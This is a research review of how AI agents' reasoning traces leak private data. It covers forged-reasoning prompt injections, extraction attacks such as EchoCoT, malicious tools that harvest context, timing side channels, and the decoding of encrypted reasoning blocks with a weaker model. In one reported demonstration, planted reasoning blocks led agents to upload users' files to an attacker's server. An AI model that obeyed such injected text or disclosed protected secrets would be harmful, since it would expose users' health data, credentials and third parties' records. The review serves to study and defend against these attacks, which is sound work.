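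This is good evidence that style can override the label, at least in the four models probed, which have 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. How strongly a model perceives injected text as the user's also predicts whether an attack will work. Across 1,000 attempts to steal a file with ordinary injected commands, the success rate rose from 2% for the text perceived least this way to 70% for the text perceived most this way.

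In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) used forged reasoning to try to extract other people's records. They gave three open-weight models the details of 150 invented bank customers, including account and social security numbers, and forbade the models to share them. The attacker was an ordinary user who controlled one message. The models refused every plain request for the data. The researchers then wrote 100 messages containing forged thoughts, such as that the user had already passed an identity check. They ran each message on each model ten times with thinking tags around the forgery and ten times without, for a total of 6,000 runs.

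At least one complete value from the database appeared in 8.6% of runs for GLM-5.3-Flash, 11.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 11.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 629 runs that leaked, 67.7% leaked only in the answer, 20.8% only in the trace and 11.4% in both. An attacker who could read only the answers would have succeeded in about 8% of all runs. Some models wrote in the trace that they were probably under attack but still wrote out the protected data there.

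These rates are averages over 100 messages that varied widely in how well they worked. An attacker would keep only the messages that work, so the averages probably understate what a competent attacker could achieve against these models. The rates also cover third-party records, not a user's own data.

Illendula and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the booking example because the attacker could not talk to the agent. The agent had to summarise a business document that contained the attack. Some attacks aimed to steal five planted secrets by connecting the agent's computer to the attacker's. Others aimed to insert a backdoor into a code repository. The researchers tried both ordinary instructions and forged reasoning. To make the forged reasoning, they openly asked a model to do the malicious task and copied its trace.

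Forged reasoning in the target's own style, with thinking tags, succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 in 50% of the backdoor runs and 42% of the theft runs, which are more relevant to user secrets. Against GLM-5.2, it succeeded in only 16% of the theft runs and none of the backdoor runs. Reasoning in GLM's style succeeded against MiniMax in 20% of the theft runs. Reasoning in MiniMax's style succeeded against GLM in 2% of the backdoor runs and none of the theft runs. Ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs.

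Imitating style may not be the only reason this worked. As the researchers acknowledge, a trace copied from a model that was carrying out the task also contains a workable plan for it, and the plan may have helped. Ye and colleagues' rephrasing test is better evidence about style because it kept the argument the same.

A user might not notice a successful attack of this kind. In 71% of the theft runs that used MiniMax's own style and tags, the agent's final answer did not mention the suspicious text, whereas it almost always mentioned the text when the attack used ordinary instructions.

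### What removing the tags achieves

An obvious defence against forged reasoning is to delete thinking tags from everything the agent reads, but how much this helps depends on the model. It cut the rate of theft from 42% to 8% for MiniMax, and the rate of leaks in the database test from 13.4% to 3.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The reduction for Qwen3.8-27B was smaller, from 13.5% to 9.8%. The rate for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rose from 10.6% to 11.8%, which could be chance. A developer would have to test the defence on their own model to know whether it worked.

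According to Ye and colleagues' theory, the attack still works without tags because the model still recognises the style. But if style overrides tags, it is less clear why removing them weakens the attack at all. Most likely, a tag typed by an attacker is one more cue that a passage is reasoning, and some models give it more weight than others. Ye and colleagues found that models also respond to other crude cues, including a plain statement that the following text comes from the user.

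Illendula and colleagues also warn that removing tags can move leaks from the answer into the trace. Their percentages support this for one of the two models they discuss, Qwen3.8-27B, in which removing the tags reduced leaks in the answer from about 117 to 65 per 1,000 runs but increased trace-only leaks from 18 to 33. In GLM-5.3-Flash, both kinds of leak fell. Trace-only leaks dropped from 19 to 11 per 1,000 runs, and became a larger share of the total only because leaks in the answer fell by a greater proportion.

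### Recovering a hidden trace

Two groups, acting as paying customers, have tried to recover the provider's proprietary reasoning itself. Neither used personal data.

In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call Reasoning Exposure Prompting. They show the target model a few worked examples in which another model's reasoning appears in the visible output, formatted like computer code, and then give it a new question. The target tends to continue the pattern and write out reasoning of its own. The researchers suspect that models learn to withhold their reasoning in conversation, and that this training carries over poorly to text that looks like code.

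To check whether the visible reasoning was genuine, they compared it with the hidden trace from the same run, using open-weight models. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Asking Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning gave a score of 0.14, and adding the worked examples raised it to 0.62.

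The worked examples also change how the model reasons, so the researchers made a second comparison, with the trace the model writes when given only the question. Qwen3-14B scored only 0.32 on this comparison. Scores across the models ranged from 0.09 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.36 for Gemma 4 31B.

Extracted reasoning that only partly matches the original can still be valuable to a competitor. When Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the exposed reasoning, its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. The study is weak evidence about user secrets, however, because an approximate card number is useless to a thief. It does establish that a model can put much of its hidden reasoning in its answer without anyone asking for it directly. Lu and colleagues left out commercial models because the providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction.

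Qu and colleagues tried to extract exact copies of the model's reasoning. Their attack, EchoCoT, depends on the reasoning trace remaining in context between tool calls. The customer asks a question and supplies a tool for the model to record its reasoning in. The model's first entry is usually a summary, which the tool rejects as incomplete before requesting a fuller one. The researchers used another AI model to refine the wording of the tool's replies on 540 practice questions, then tested the attack on 360 others.

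A copy counted as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens matched. By this standard, the attack succeeded on 66.4% of questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41.9% for GLM-5.2 and 30.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Reasoning Exposure Prompting succeeded on less than 2% of questions for the same three models. In one case, DeepSeek copied a trace of 21,106 tokens and 1,132 lines with only three lines changed, all in notation.

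No copy met the standard on the first tool call, and successes began only after the tool had rejected an entry. Repeating the request helped, as in the invented example above, though the requests here were far from independent. The attack usually failed because the copy was too short, and the researchers found no outright refusals among those short copies. They also confirmed that the attack needs the retained trace, since it never succeeded once they removed the trace from the context.

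Commercial models resisted the original wording, so Qu and colleagues added forged reasoning in which the model appears to talk itself into complying. The real traces are hidden, so they could not compare the results with them and relied on the trace length that the provider reports. They tested 400 questions on each of five models.

| Model | Length within 10% | Length 10% to 30% out | Length more than 30% out |
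|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.5% | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 32.0% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 10.8% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 16.5% |

A matching length is weak evidence that the extracted text is a copy of the model's reasoning, since the model could write a new account of about the same length. Where providers' summaries were available and the length matched to within 30%, Qu and colleagues also checked the extracted text against the summaries. On average, the text supported between 85% and 99% of the claims in the summary, but a new account of the same solution would also support most of them.

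Models can produce such accounts. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave newer commercial models a tool with a text field for reasoning and switched off their built-in reasoning where they could. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% of 80 competition mathematics problems with no reasoning, 91.3% when it reasoned in the tool's field and 97.5% with its built-in reasoning. Writing in the field helped the model solve problems, and the text was new because there was no hidden trace to copy. Some of what Qu and colleagues extracted from Gemini and Claude may also be new text. But given how exactly the open-weight models copied their traces, at least some of it is very probably genuine.

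Whether the text is a copy of the earlier reasoning matters less for the user's privacy. If the booking agent writes a new explanation of why it left the age box empty, it may well look up the user's age in the profile and write it down again. Removing the old trace from the context would prevent the agent from copying it, but not from looking up the age again.

### When the attacker supplies only the tool

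In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote the question, supplied the tool and read the reported length of the trace. An attacker who publishes a malicious restaurant-booking tool controls only the tool. Qu and colleagues did not test whether EchoCoT would work in that case.

Parts of the inference are fairly safe. The stranger's tool can reply to the agent within the same turn, while the trace is still in context, and the stranger can refine the wording beforehand by testing it on their own copy of the agent. However, they would not see the reported length, which Qu and colleagues used to refine the attack and to pick the best copy of the trace, and they could not have the user ask the agent to archive its reasoning. But the stranger needs only the one line of the trace that mentions epilepsy.

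The closest demonstrations come from the security company HiddenLayer and concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, researchers gave a tool that adds two numbers extra input fields for information such as the conversation history and the model's chain of thought. Models filled these in, although addition requires neither. In *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) extended the attack to several models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and to the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps and the coding editor Cursor. They obtained system prompts and other sensitive information.

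These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. They also don't show whether the text a model writes in a field labelled as its chain of thought is copied from its hidden trace or newly written in response to the request. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, have no separate trace to copy.

There are better measurements for the rest of the context. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described an attack in which a tool's description tells the model to send the tool the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such descriptions by training a model to invent a tool name and description that would lead an agent to choose the tool and pass it private context as though the tool needed it. The attacker never sees the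 user's conversation and only has to get the user to install the tool.

The tests used 200 simulated users with requests about matters such as health, money and travel. When the target was the user's request, an agent running on Qwen3-8B chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases and then passed the request on almost word for word. When the target was the conversation history, it chose the tool in 89% of cases and passed on a slightly less exact copy. The researchers had trained against Qwen3-8B, but the same tools also worked on other models. With GPT-5.1, the agent chose them in 71% of cases when the target was the request and 67% when it was the history.

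The figure for a real product was lower. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases when it had 20 tools to pick from, and in those cases it gave away most of the targeted context. That rate is still high, since an agent may choose among its tools many times a day and the user doesn't know that one of them is malicious. Jia and colleagues count an agent's reasoning steps as part of its context, but they did not try to extract those steps.

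An attacker may not need a tool to extract a secret. Rahman and Kim (*The Framing Gap*, 2026) tested an agent that held a confidential value in its context and read web pages written by an attacker. Plain commands to send the value never worked, but reworded ones worked in 31.9% of cases. When they removed the agent's confidentiality policy, plain commands still failed and the success rate of reworded ones rose only to 38.1%, a change within the margin of error. They conclude that the attack worked because the agent mistook data for instructions, not because it overcame the agent's reluctance to share. A filter on outgoing text also failed when the agent disguised the value with a simple letter-substitution cipher that the filter wasn't built to recognise.

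In both studies, the attacker took the data directly from the context, without needing the trace. A booking agent that has the user's whole profile in its context is therefore vulnerable to a malicious tool or web page even if epilepsy never appears in its reasoning. The trace mainly gives this kind of attacker another way to get the data if the first attempt fails.

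## Replay tests on encrypted reasoning from commercial models

Someone who steals the booking agent's log can't question the live agent, so attacks that persuade an agent to repeat its reasoning don't help directly. If the agent runs on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, its reasoning appears in the log at most as a summary and an encrypted block. In July 2026, an attacker could still recover the text of most such blocks by giving them to another model from the same provider.

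### What the encryption guarantees

The customer's software stores each block and returns it with the next request, so the provider must be able to detect any changes to it. No provider had described its encryption in detail by July 2026, so researchers had to infer how it worked. For *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green examined blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI. The blocks were longer when a model reasoned for longer, and the server rejected a block if he changed any of the encrypted data. Anthropic calls its version a signature, but he found no digital signature in it. Both companies seemed to be using authenticated encryption, a standard method that hides a text and reveals any tampering.

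This method takes a secret key K, a number N that the provider uses only once, the reasoning R, and optional associated data A that stays readable, such as the model's name. It produces encrypted text C and a short tag T. When a block comes back, the provider uses K to check that T matches N, A and C, and rejects the block if it doesn't. Without K, nobody can read R or make a valid tag for an altered block.

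A valid tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it since. To confirm that the block also belongs to the customer sending it and to the current conversation, the provider must include those details and check them.

### Replaying a block in another account

In May 2026 Matthew Green tested whether the providers made such a check by sending back unaltered blocks of encrypted reasoning in the wrong order, in new sessions and from different accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted them all. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another, while the Claude models did so less consistently. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key to protect all its customers' reasoning. This matters most to customers who have asked a provider to retain none of their data, because their reasoning would depend on the same key as everyone else's.

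A server can accept a block without the model using it, and most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect. In the clearest exception, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number in one session. When Matthew Green replayed the block from that session in a new session on another account, the model gave the same number without being asked.

He could not reliably read blocks this way. When he told the model in the first session to withhold some data from the user, it mostly continued to do so after the replay, however cooperative he tried to make the second session. He suspected that the right request would extract the data, and published his results partly so that others could look for that request.

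### What the length of the reasoning gives away

Matthew Green also found a way to learn about hidden reasoning without decrypting it. The size of an encrypted block, the token count the provider reports and the time the model takes to reply each show roughly how long the model reasoned. Security researchers call this kind of indirect evidence a side channel.

He put an eight-bit secret in an application's instructions, with strict orders never to reveal it. Posing as a malicious user, he asked the model to do a simple calculation if a particular bit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible reply either way. In 80 trials, ten for each bit, the amount of reasoning revealed the bits. Reply times carried a very similar signal, so the method should also work for an attacker with only a chat window.

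This recovered secrets, but only ones he had planted. He also tried to extract the companies' own system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models, but found that neither company adds one when a customer uses its models through the developer interface. The models produced plausible but invented prompts instead. The ChatGPT and Claude websites do use system prompts, but he did not test those sites.

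For a personal agent, this side channel threatens simple facts more than long numbers. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so at ten trials per bit an attacker would need more than 500 requests. Whether the user has epilepsy is a single bit, so ten requests might be enough. But an attacker such as a restaurant would have to persuade the user's agent to do a strange calculation that depends on the user's health, and time the replies while the agent was also loading web pages and waiting for tools. Matthew Green had neither problem because he was talking directly to the model.

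He reported the replays and the side channels to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. He thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before someone found a harmful use for them.

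### Three kinds of portability

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and distinguished three ways a block of encrypted reasoning could be portable.

Portability across sessions lets a customer reuse a block from one conversation in another. On its own, this mostly helps people who want to manipulate a model with its own old reasoning or extract reasoning they have paid for. Portability across users lets an attacker do the same with a stranger's block, which makes stolen or published logs useful to the attacker. Portability across models lets the attacker choose which model reads the block.

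All three have innocent uses. A customer may want to shorten a long conversation, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through, without losing the earlier reasoning. Tying each block to its exact origin would disrupt these uses, and most providers had chosen the simpler, more permissive design.

The researchers tested portability across models by giving each model blocks from the others and seeing whether it made use of them.

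| Provider | Models tested | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could use every other model's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5; GPT-5-mini; o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all six; each older model could use only its own |
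| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | Every model could use every other model's blocks |

Matthew Green had less success with the Claude models in May, possibly because some of them discard reasoning from earlier turns. A replayed block then has an effect only if it is placed in the right part of the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues worked out which position works for each model.

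Fable 5 was the strongest Claude model in the test. Its blocks show that Anthropic could already stop weaker models from reading a stronger model's reasoning, and had done so for Fable 5 before the researchers reported the problem.

### Using a weaker model as the decoder

Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and some also filter requests and replies for extraction attempts. Cheaper models from the same provider often have weaker protections. Panfilov and colleagues therefore took a block of encrypted reasoning from a strong model, placed it in a request to a weak one as if it were the weak model's own reasoning, and told the weak model to copy it out. The provider's server decrypted the block, as it would in any conversation, so the attacker didn't need the key. The weak model then wrote the text in its answer.

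The replay tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6 as decoders. In the main test, Haiku copied out every block of encrypted Claude reasoning when given a single fixed request. Luna was harder to use and needed different requests for different blocks, repeated attempts and workarounds for its safeguards. The difficulty of extracting a block therefore depended on which model that could read it had the weakest protections, regardless of how well protected the model that wrote it was.

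The method suits an attacker with a large collection of other people's logs. The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 long traces with Haiku would cost about $720. Decoding does not use the stronger model, so a provider that monitored only that model for suspicious requests would not detect it. Panfilov and colleagues used the same method on blocks from publicly shared logs and recovered real passwords and personal data.

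### How closely the decoded text matches the original

To test whether the weak model had made up the decoded text, Panfilov and colleagues gave each source model 120 competitive programming problems and decoded the resulting blocks. They then divided the length of the decoded text by the number of reasoning tokens that the provider had charged for. To measure both lengths on the same scale, they sent the decoded text back to the source model as input and used the provider's token count.

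Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of decoded to original length of 1.00 for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of the decoded traces were within 5% of the original. Some very long traces were incomplete because the researchers limited each decoded text to 12,000 tokens.

These close length matches are much stronger evidence than the looser ones Qu and colleagues got from commercial models, because a weaker model solving each problem afresh would be very unlikely to match the stronger model's length so closely and so often.

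Length is still only an indirect measure of accuracy. The providers don't publish the original traces, so the researchers could not compare the two texts word by word. A few wrong words may not matter in algebra or programming, but one wrong digit in a card number makes the result useless without changing its length. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, a 5% difference in length is 250 tokens, more than enough to include or omit the sentence about epilepsy.

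The secrets themselves provide a better check, because most of those that Panfilov and colleagues decoded from real users' public logs also appeared in the visible part of the same log. If the decoder received only the encrypted block, as their description implies, it could not have guessed them. The social security number that reappeared in Matthew Green's test is one similar example. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that the decoded text was mostly genuine, but it doesn't give an error rate for names and numbers.

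### Planted blocks

Portability also allowed the reverse attack, in which the attacker supplies a block for the victim to use. The attacker can tell a model to follow a malicious rule, let it reason about the rule, and keep the encrypted block that the provider returns. The block has to come from the provider because one written by hand would have no valid tag.

Panfilov and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini and a rule about sending copies of presentations to an outside server. They put the resulting block into a conversation with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file to the attacker's server. In another test, they placed a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research session by Opus 4.7. When they continued the session as the victim would, Opus kept notes on its research methods and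 uploaded them to the attacker after every change.

The model produced the planted block itself, and the server delivers it as the model's own earlier reasoning, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate the model's style the way Ye and colleagues did when they put forged reasoning on web pages. The instruction also doesn't appear in the visible conversation, so neither the user nor a filter that reads only that conversation can find it.

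The agent's later actions can still be visible. For example, a programmer who read the presentation script would see the upload. A company could also block its agents from contacting unknown servers.

These were demonstrations, and the researchers give no success rate. The victim also has to load a session that someone else prepared. People do this to continue an expensive research run without repeating it, but a person booking a restaurant would have little reason to. Matthew Green warned of another risk to users. If a poorly built chat service lets outsiders insert structured data into a conversation, they could insert a reasoning block too.

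### The providers' response

Panfilov and colleagues told all three providers about the flaws before publishing, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The providers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their decoding results. They attribute this largely to stricter checks on returned blocks, such as tying each block to the conversation and model it came from. Their failure to repeat the attacks is good evidence that those attacks no longer work, but weaker evidence that variations they did not try would also fail.

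OpenAI and Anthropic have both introduced such checks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article for customers, describes how the server checks whether the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any of the messages that came before a block. If so, the server returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the block and lets the model continue. The company says it added the check because a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

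A separate check ensures that only the account that produced a block, or a linked account in the same organisation, can use it. Anthropic says this helps protect private information in a shared or leaked transcript. Its position has changed since May, when it saw no security implications in replays.

Neither check covers every model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation for developers and the company's other pages give these rules as of December 2026:

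| Model that wrote the block | Conversation check | Account check | Other models that can read the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes | Only each other |
| Fable 5.1 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | No | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | No | The Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 models |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
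| Haiku 5.5 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | None | No | Every Claude model |

With the newer models, customers keep the reasoning when they move a conversation to a stronger model but lose it when they move to a weaker one. This removes the weak decoder that the July attack relied on.

Among the older models, however, Haiku 4.5 can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, the pair that Panfilov and colleagues use to illustrate their attack. The attack no longer works, so something other than incompatibility must be preventing it. The most likely explanation is the improved classifiers that Anthropic mentions, which are programs that look for signs of extraction. A classifier gives less assurance than a check on the block itself, because an attacker may find a request that it fails to flag.

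The conversation check also gives less protection against a stolen log than against a stolen block. If the log is complete, including the system prompt and tool definitions, a thief can resend the conversation unaltered with a new request at the end. Nothing before the block has changed, so it should pass the check. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the conversation checks they propose. Only the account check stops a thief who uses an unrelated account, and it doesn't apply to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. The thief would still have to get one of Anthropic's strongest models to reveal the reasoning, which is much harder than with Haiku 4.5.

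Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by unauthorised distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. These figures describe large campaigns to copy the provider's proprietary reasoning, where a 99% reduction is a serious setback because training a model takes a huge number of traces. They do not measure the risk to individual users, since a thief needs only one block of reasoning to learn a person's diagnosis.

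### What the model still has to read

Changing the encryption cannot hide the reasoning from the model that uses it, because the provider must decrypt each returned block and put the text in the model's context. Anyone who can influence the model can then try to make it repeat the text. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as only "semi-hidden", unless the model can resist every such attempt.

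The new checks don't stop an attack by a restaurant that is talking to the booking agent. The restaurant's messages arrive in the original conversation, on the original account, and are read by the same model that wrote the reasoning. The checks therefore pass, and the server decrypts the block as usual. EchoCoT, the attack by Qu and colleagues, works this way, without moving a block. Binding a block to its origin protects the user from somebody who steals the log, but not from somebody who can interact with the agent while it is running.

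In a live conversation, the remaining protections are the model's own refusal and any filters around it. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, and that the response will then give "reasoning_extraction" as the reason. Panfilov and colleagues also want providers to train models to refuse to transcribe reasoning, even when the encrypted block is valid.

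Refusal would not close the side channel, because the attacker learns from how long the model reasons, without the model having to state the secret. Matthew Green doubts that better encryption could help either. A model could check whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about the secret, but he points out that this check often requires reasoning too.

Customers can reduce the risk by deleting reasoning blocks they no longer need, but they cannot tell which ones contain a secret. Anthropic advises anyone who removes a secret from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after the secret first appeared. If the booking agent read its user's profile at the start, following this advice would mean removing all of its reasoning blocks.

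## Secrets found in publicly shared agent logs

Developers publish logs of their agents' sessions so that other people can check a result, reuse the data or continue a long run. Until August 2026, a stranger who found such a log could often decode its reasoning by giving the encrypted blocks to a weaker model. Panfilov and colleagues did this on a large scale with logs from Hugging Face and GitHub. Many of the sessions came from real users, whereas the laboratory tests of leakage used invented people.

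### How the researchers searched the logs

The researchers collected 6,708 sessions that still contained reasoning blocks, and decoded 315,320 blocks. GPT models wrote 237,209 of these and Claude models wrote the other 78,111. The search also covered Gemini sessions, but the results include no Gemini blocks.

That was too much text for people to read, so language models judged it. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every block and flagged 27,165 (8.6%) as possibly containing something sensitive. Many were false alarms, such as a placeholder or the name of a setting with no value attached. A second judge examined 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found at least one real sensitive item in 1,028.

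Those 1,028 blocks are 0.3% of the total, but the true rate may be higher because about 20,000 flagged blocks never reached the second judge. If those contained real items as often as the 6,950 it examined, the count would rise to about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%. The researchers don't explain how they chose the 6,950, so the unexamined blocks could also be mostly false alarms.

In other respects, the second judge probably overcounted. It was instructed to consider only a value's form, so it counted a correctly formatted key even if the user had said that the key had expired or was only for testing. It also counted doubtful cases as real. The totals therefore count well-formed secrets, and the researchers don't report testing whether any still worked. They deleted the secrets after counting them.

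### Why the unit of counting matters

At least one private item appeared in 0.3% of blocks but in 4.9% of sessions (328 of 6,708). The session rate is higher because sessions averaged 47 blocks, and a session counts as a leak if any of its blocks leaks. If leaks had occurred at random and every session had 47 blocks, about 14% of sessions would have contained one. The real figure is lower partly because leaks cluster. An agent working with a password may mention it several times, and the affected sessions had about three leaking blocks each.

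People publish whole sessions, so the session rate is the better measure of a publisher's risk. The block rate is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort, since an attacker would have to decode about 300 blocks for each one that contains anything private.

Neither rate counts distinct secrets, and the same secret can appear many times. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording what coding agents do, includes a search of one developer's own logs. The search found 208 near-certain matches for access tokens, but these were copies of only five tokens.

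Panfilov and colleagues' two rates also include benchmark sessions, in which agents attempt standard tests, sometimes with invented personal data. The paper gives no separate rate for real users.

### Reconciling the totals

Other accounts usually cite 367 personal items and 182 credentials. These figures count distinct values, including those from benchmark sessions. The paper also gives a total of 912, which adds 363 technical identifiers, such as internal web addresses and file paths. Another 29 items categorised as "other" bring the full count to 941, or 704 without the benchmark sessions.

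| Type of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, absent from the visible chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The total of 704 overstates the harm, because 279 of the items are file or repository paths. The second judge was instructed to reject paths, but it sometimes assessed several values together and had to accept the whole group if any one was real, which is probably how the paths got through. The most relevant figures for privacy are the 204 personal items and 126 credentials from genuine sessions.

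The credentials were 62 API keys (which let software use a service on the owner's account), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private encryption keys. The personal items included 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses. Some of this information belonged to people other than the user. One trace by Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed customers of what appears to be a hair salon by name, with their treatments and prices. The researchers did not count third-party records separately from users' own data, so the study can't show how much of each was exposed.

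### Items missing from the visible chat

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same log, including 51 of the 62 API keys. An attacker could have found those without decoding anything. The other 64 items appeared only in the reasoning. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* describes all 64 as credentials, but only 16 were.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest two causes. The user may have removed the item from the visible text before publishing but been unable to see or edit the copy in the encrypted block. Or the item may have come from the model's memory, which keeps information from earlier sessions, and never appeared in the visible text of this one. In one decoded trace, Claude Opus 4.7 gives the address of a database server and cites memory as the source, which shows that memory can bring in such details. The researchers don't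 say whether that address was among the 64.

Copying errors are another possible cause. If the weaker model got one character of a key wrong, the copy would not match anything in the visible log and could look like a secret that existed only in the reasoning. Long random strings are the easiest to miscopy, and 18% of the API keys were missing from the visible text, compared with 3% of the names. But scrubbing could produce the same pattern, because scanning software recognises the format of an API key much more easily than it recognises a name, so these explanations can't be distinguished from the counts alone.

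The count of 64 items also understates the problem for users who remove such items from the visible text before publishing. The encrypted blocks contained all 704, so these users would still have published all of them.

### When a request to remove secrets creates a list of them

Panfilov and colleagues found that requests to clean up a session or project repeatedly triggered leaks, though they give no count. In one case, a developer preparing to publish a code repository asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 Codex to remove the sensitive material. The agent had to identify the API keys to replace them, and it wrote them out in its reasoning as the values to remove.

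An agent can correctly replace the keys in a repository's files and still cause a leak. Its completion report doesn't repeat the keys, but the session log now contains a list of them in an encrypted block. If the developer publishes that log with the repository, a scanner will find no keys in the readable text and can't read the block. Anyone who decodes the block gets the keys together in one place, already identified as secrets.

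A model can also copy a secret into its reasoning when nobody has asked for a clean-up. In another public session, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, noted that this was a security problem, and decided not to repeat the key in its reply.

The problem could easily affect a personal agent. Suppose the diner asks the agent to remove anything medical from the booking notes before sending them to friends. The agent may well write in its trace that it has to delete the line about epilepsy. The friends receive clean notes, but the log contains a new copy of the diagnosis. The diner could avoid this by running an ordinary search-and-replace program outside the session, but only if they already know what to remove.

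### What the sample can support

The logs came from people who chose to publish them, mostly developers, and the researchers say their search was not exhaustive. The kinds of secrets they found reflect the work the agents were doing. Genuine sessions contained many API keys, but all nine payment card numbers and six of the seven government identity numbers came from benchmarks.

The benchmark sessions are closer to the work of a private assistant. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was booking a flight for an invented customer, and its reasoning included the customer's private details. The researchers also compared 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 with 81 by GPT-5.5 on the same set of browser tasks. The invented customer's password or session token appeared in Opus's reasoning but never in GPT-5.5's. The two models may not have seen the same information in every run, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5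 is less likely to include secrets in its reasoning. These sessions show that an assistant's reasoning can contain such data, but not how often this happens in real use.

Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, because people publish their less sensitive work and may clean it first. The logs in *Soei* give this a little support. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of the developer's 45 sessions, or 36%. The affected records included 44 of the developer's prompts, 654 agent messages and 628 tool inputs, so the agents had spread these strings much further than the developer had. But the logs come from one person's work, and the search matched patterns without confirming that they were secrets and covered more than the agents' reasoning.

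The 6,708 sessions are also a small part of what is public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions, nearly 95 times as many, from GitHub's own agent platform. GitHub displays the logs of agents working on public repositories, so the researchers didn't need to ask developers to opt in. The logs include readable reasoning text, though this is probably a summary for models whose providers hide the full trace. Richards and colleagues left out the names and email addresses in users' profiles, but they describe no search for secrets in the logs themselves, which could be done without breaking any encryption.

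### Documented incidents

Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover secrets from published reasoning, but there is no well-documented case of a criminal obtaining a user's secret from a model's reasoning through a log, a monitoring tool or a shared transcript. Such a theft would be hard to notice, because the thief could copy a public file and decode it using their own account, and the victim might see only that somebody had used a key.

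Criminals have, however, used secrets from other parts of agent logs. The best-documented case is a breach at Cursor, which makes the coding editor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the breach began when an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to its supplier Fireworks AI. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key gave access to a store of old coding-agent logs, mostly from 2025, some of which still contained API credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems.

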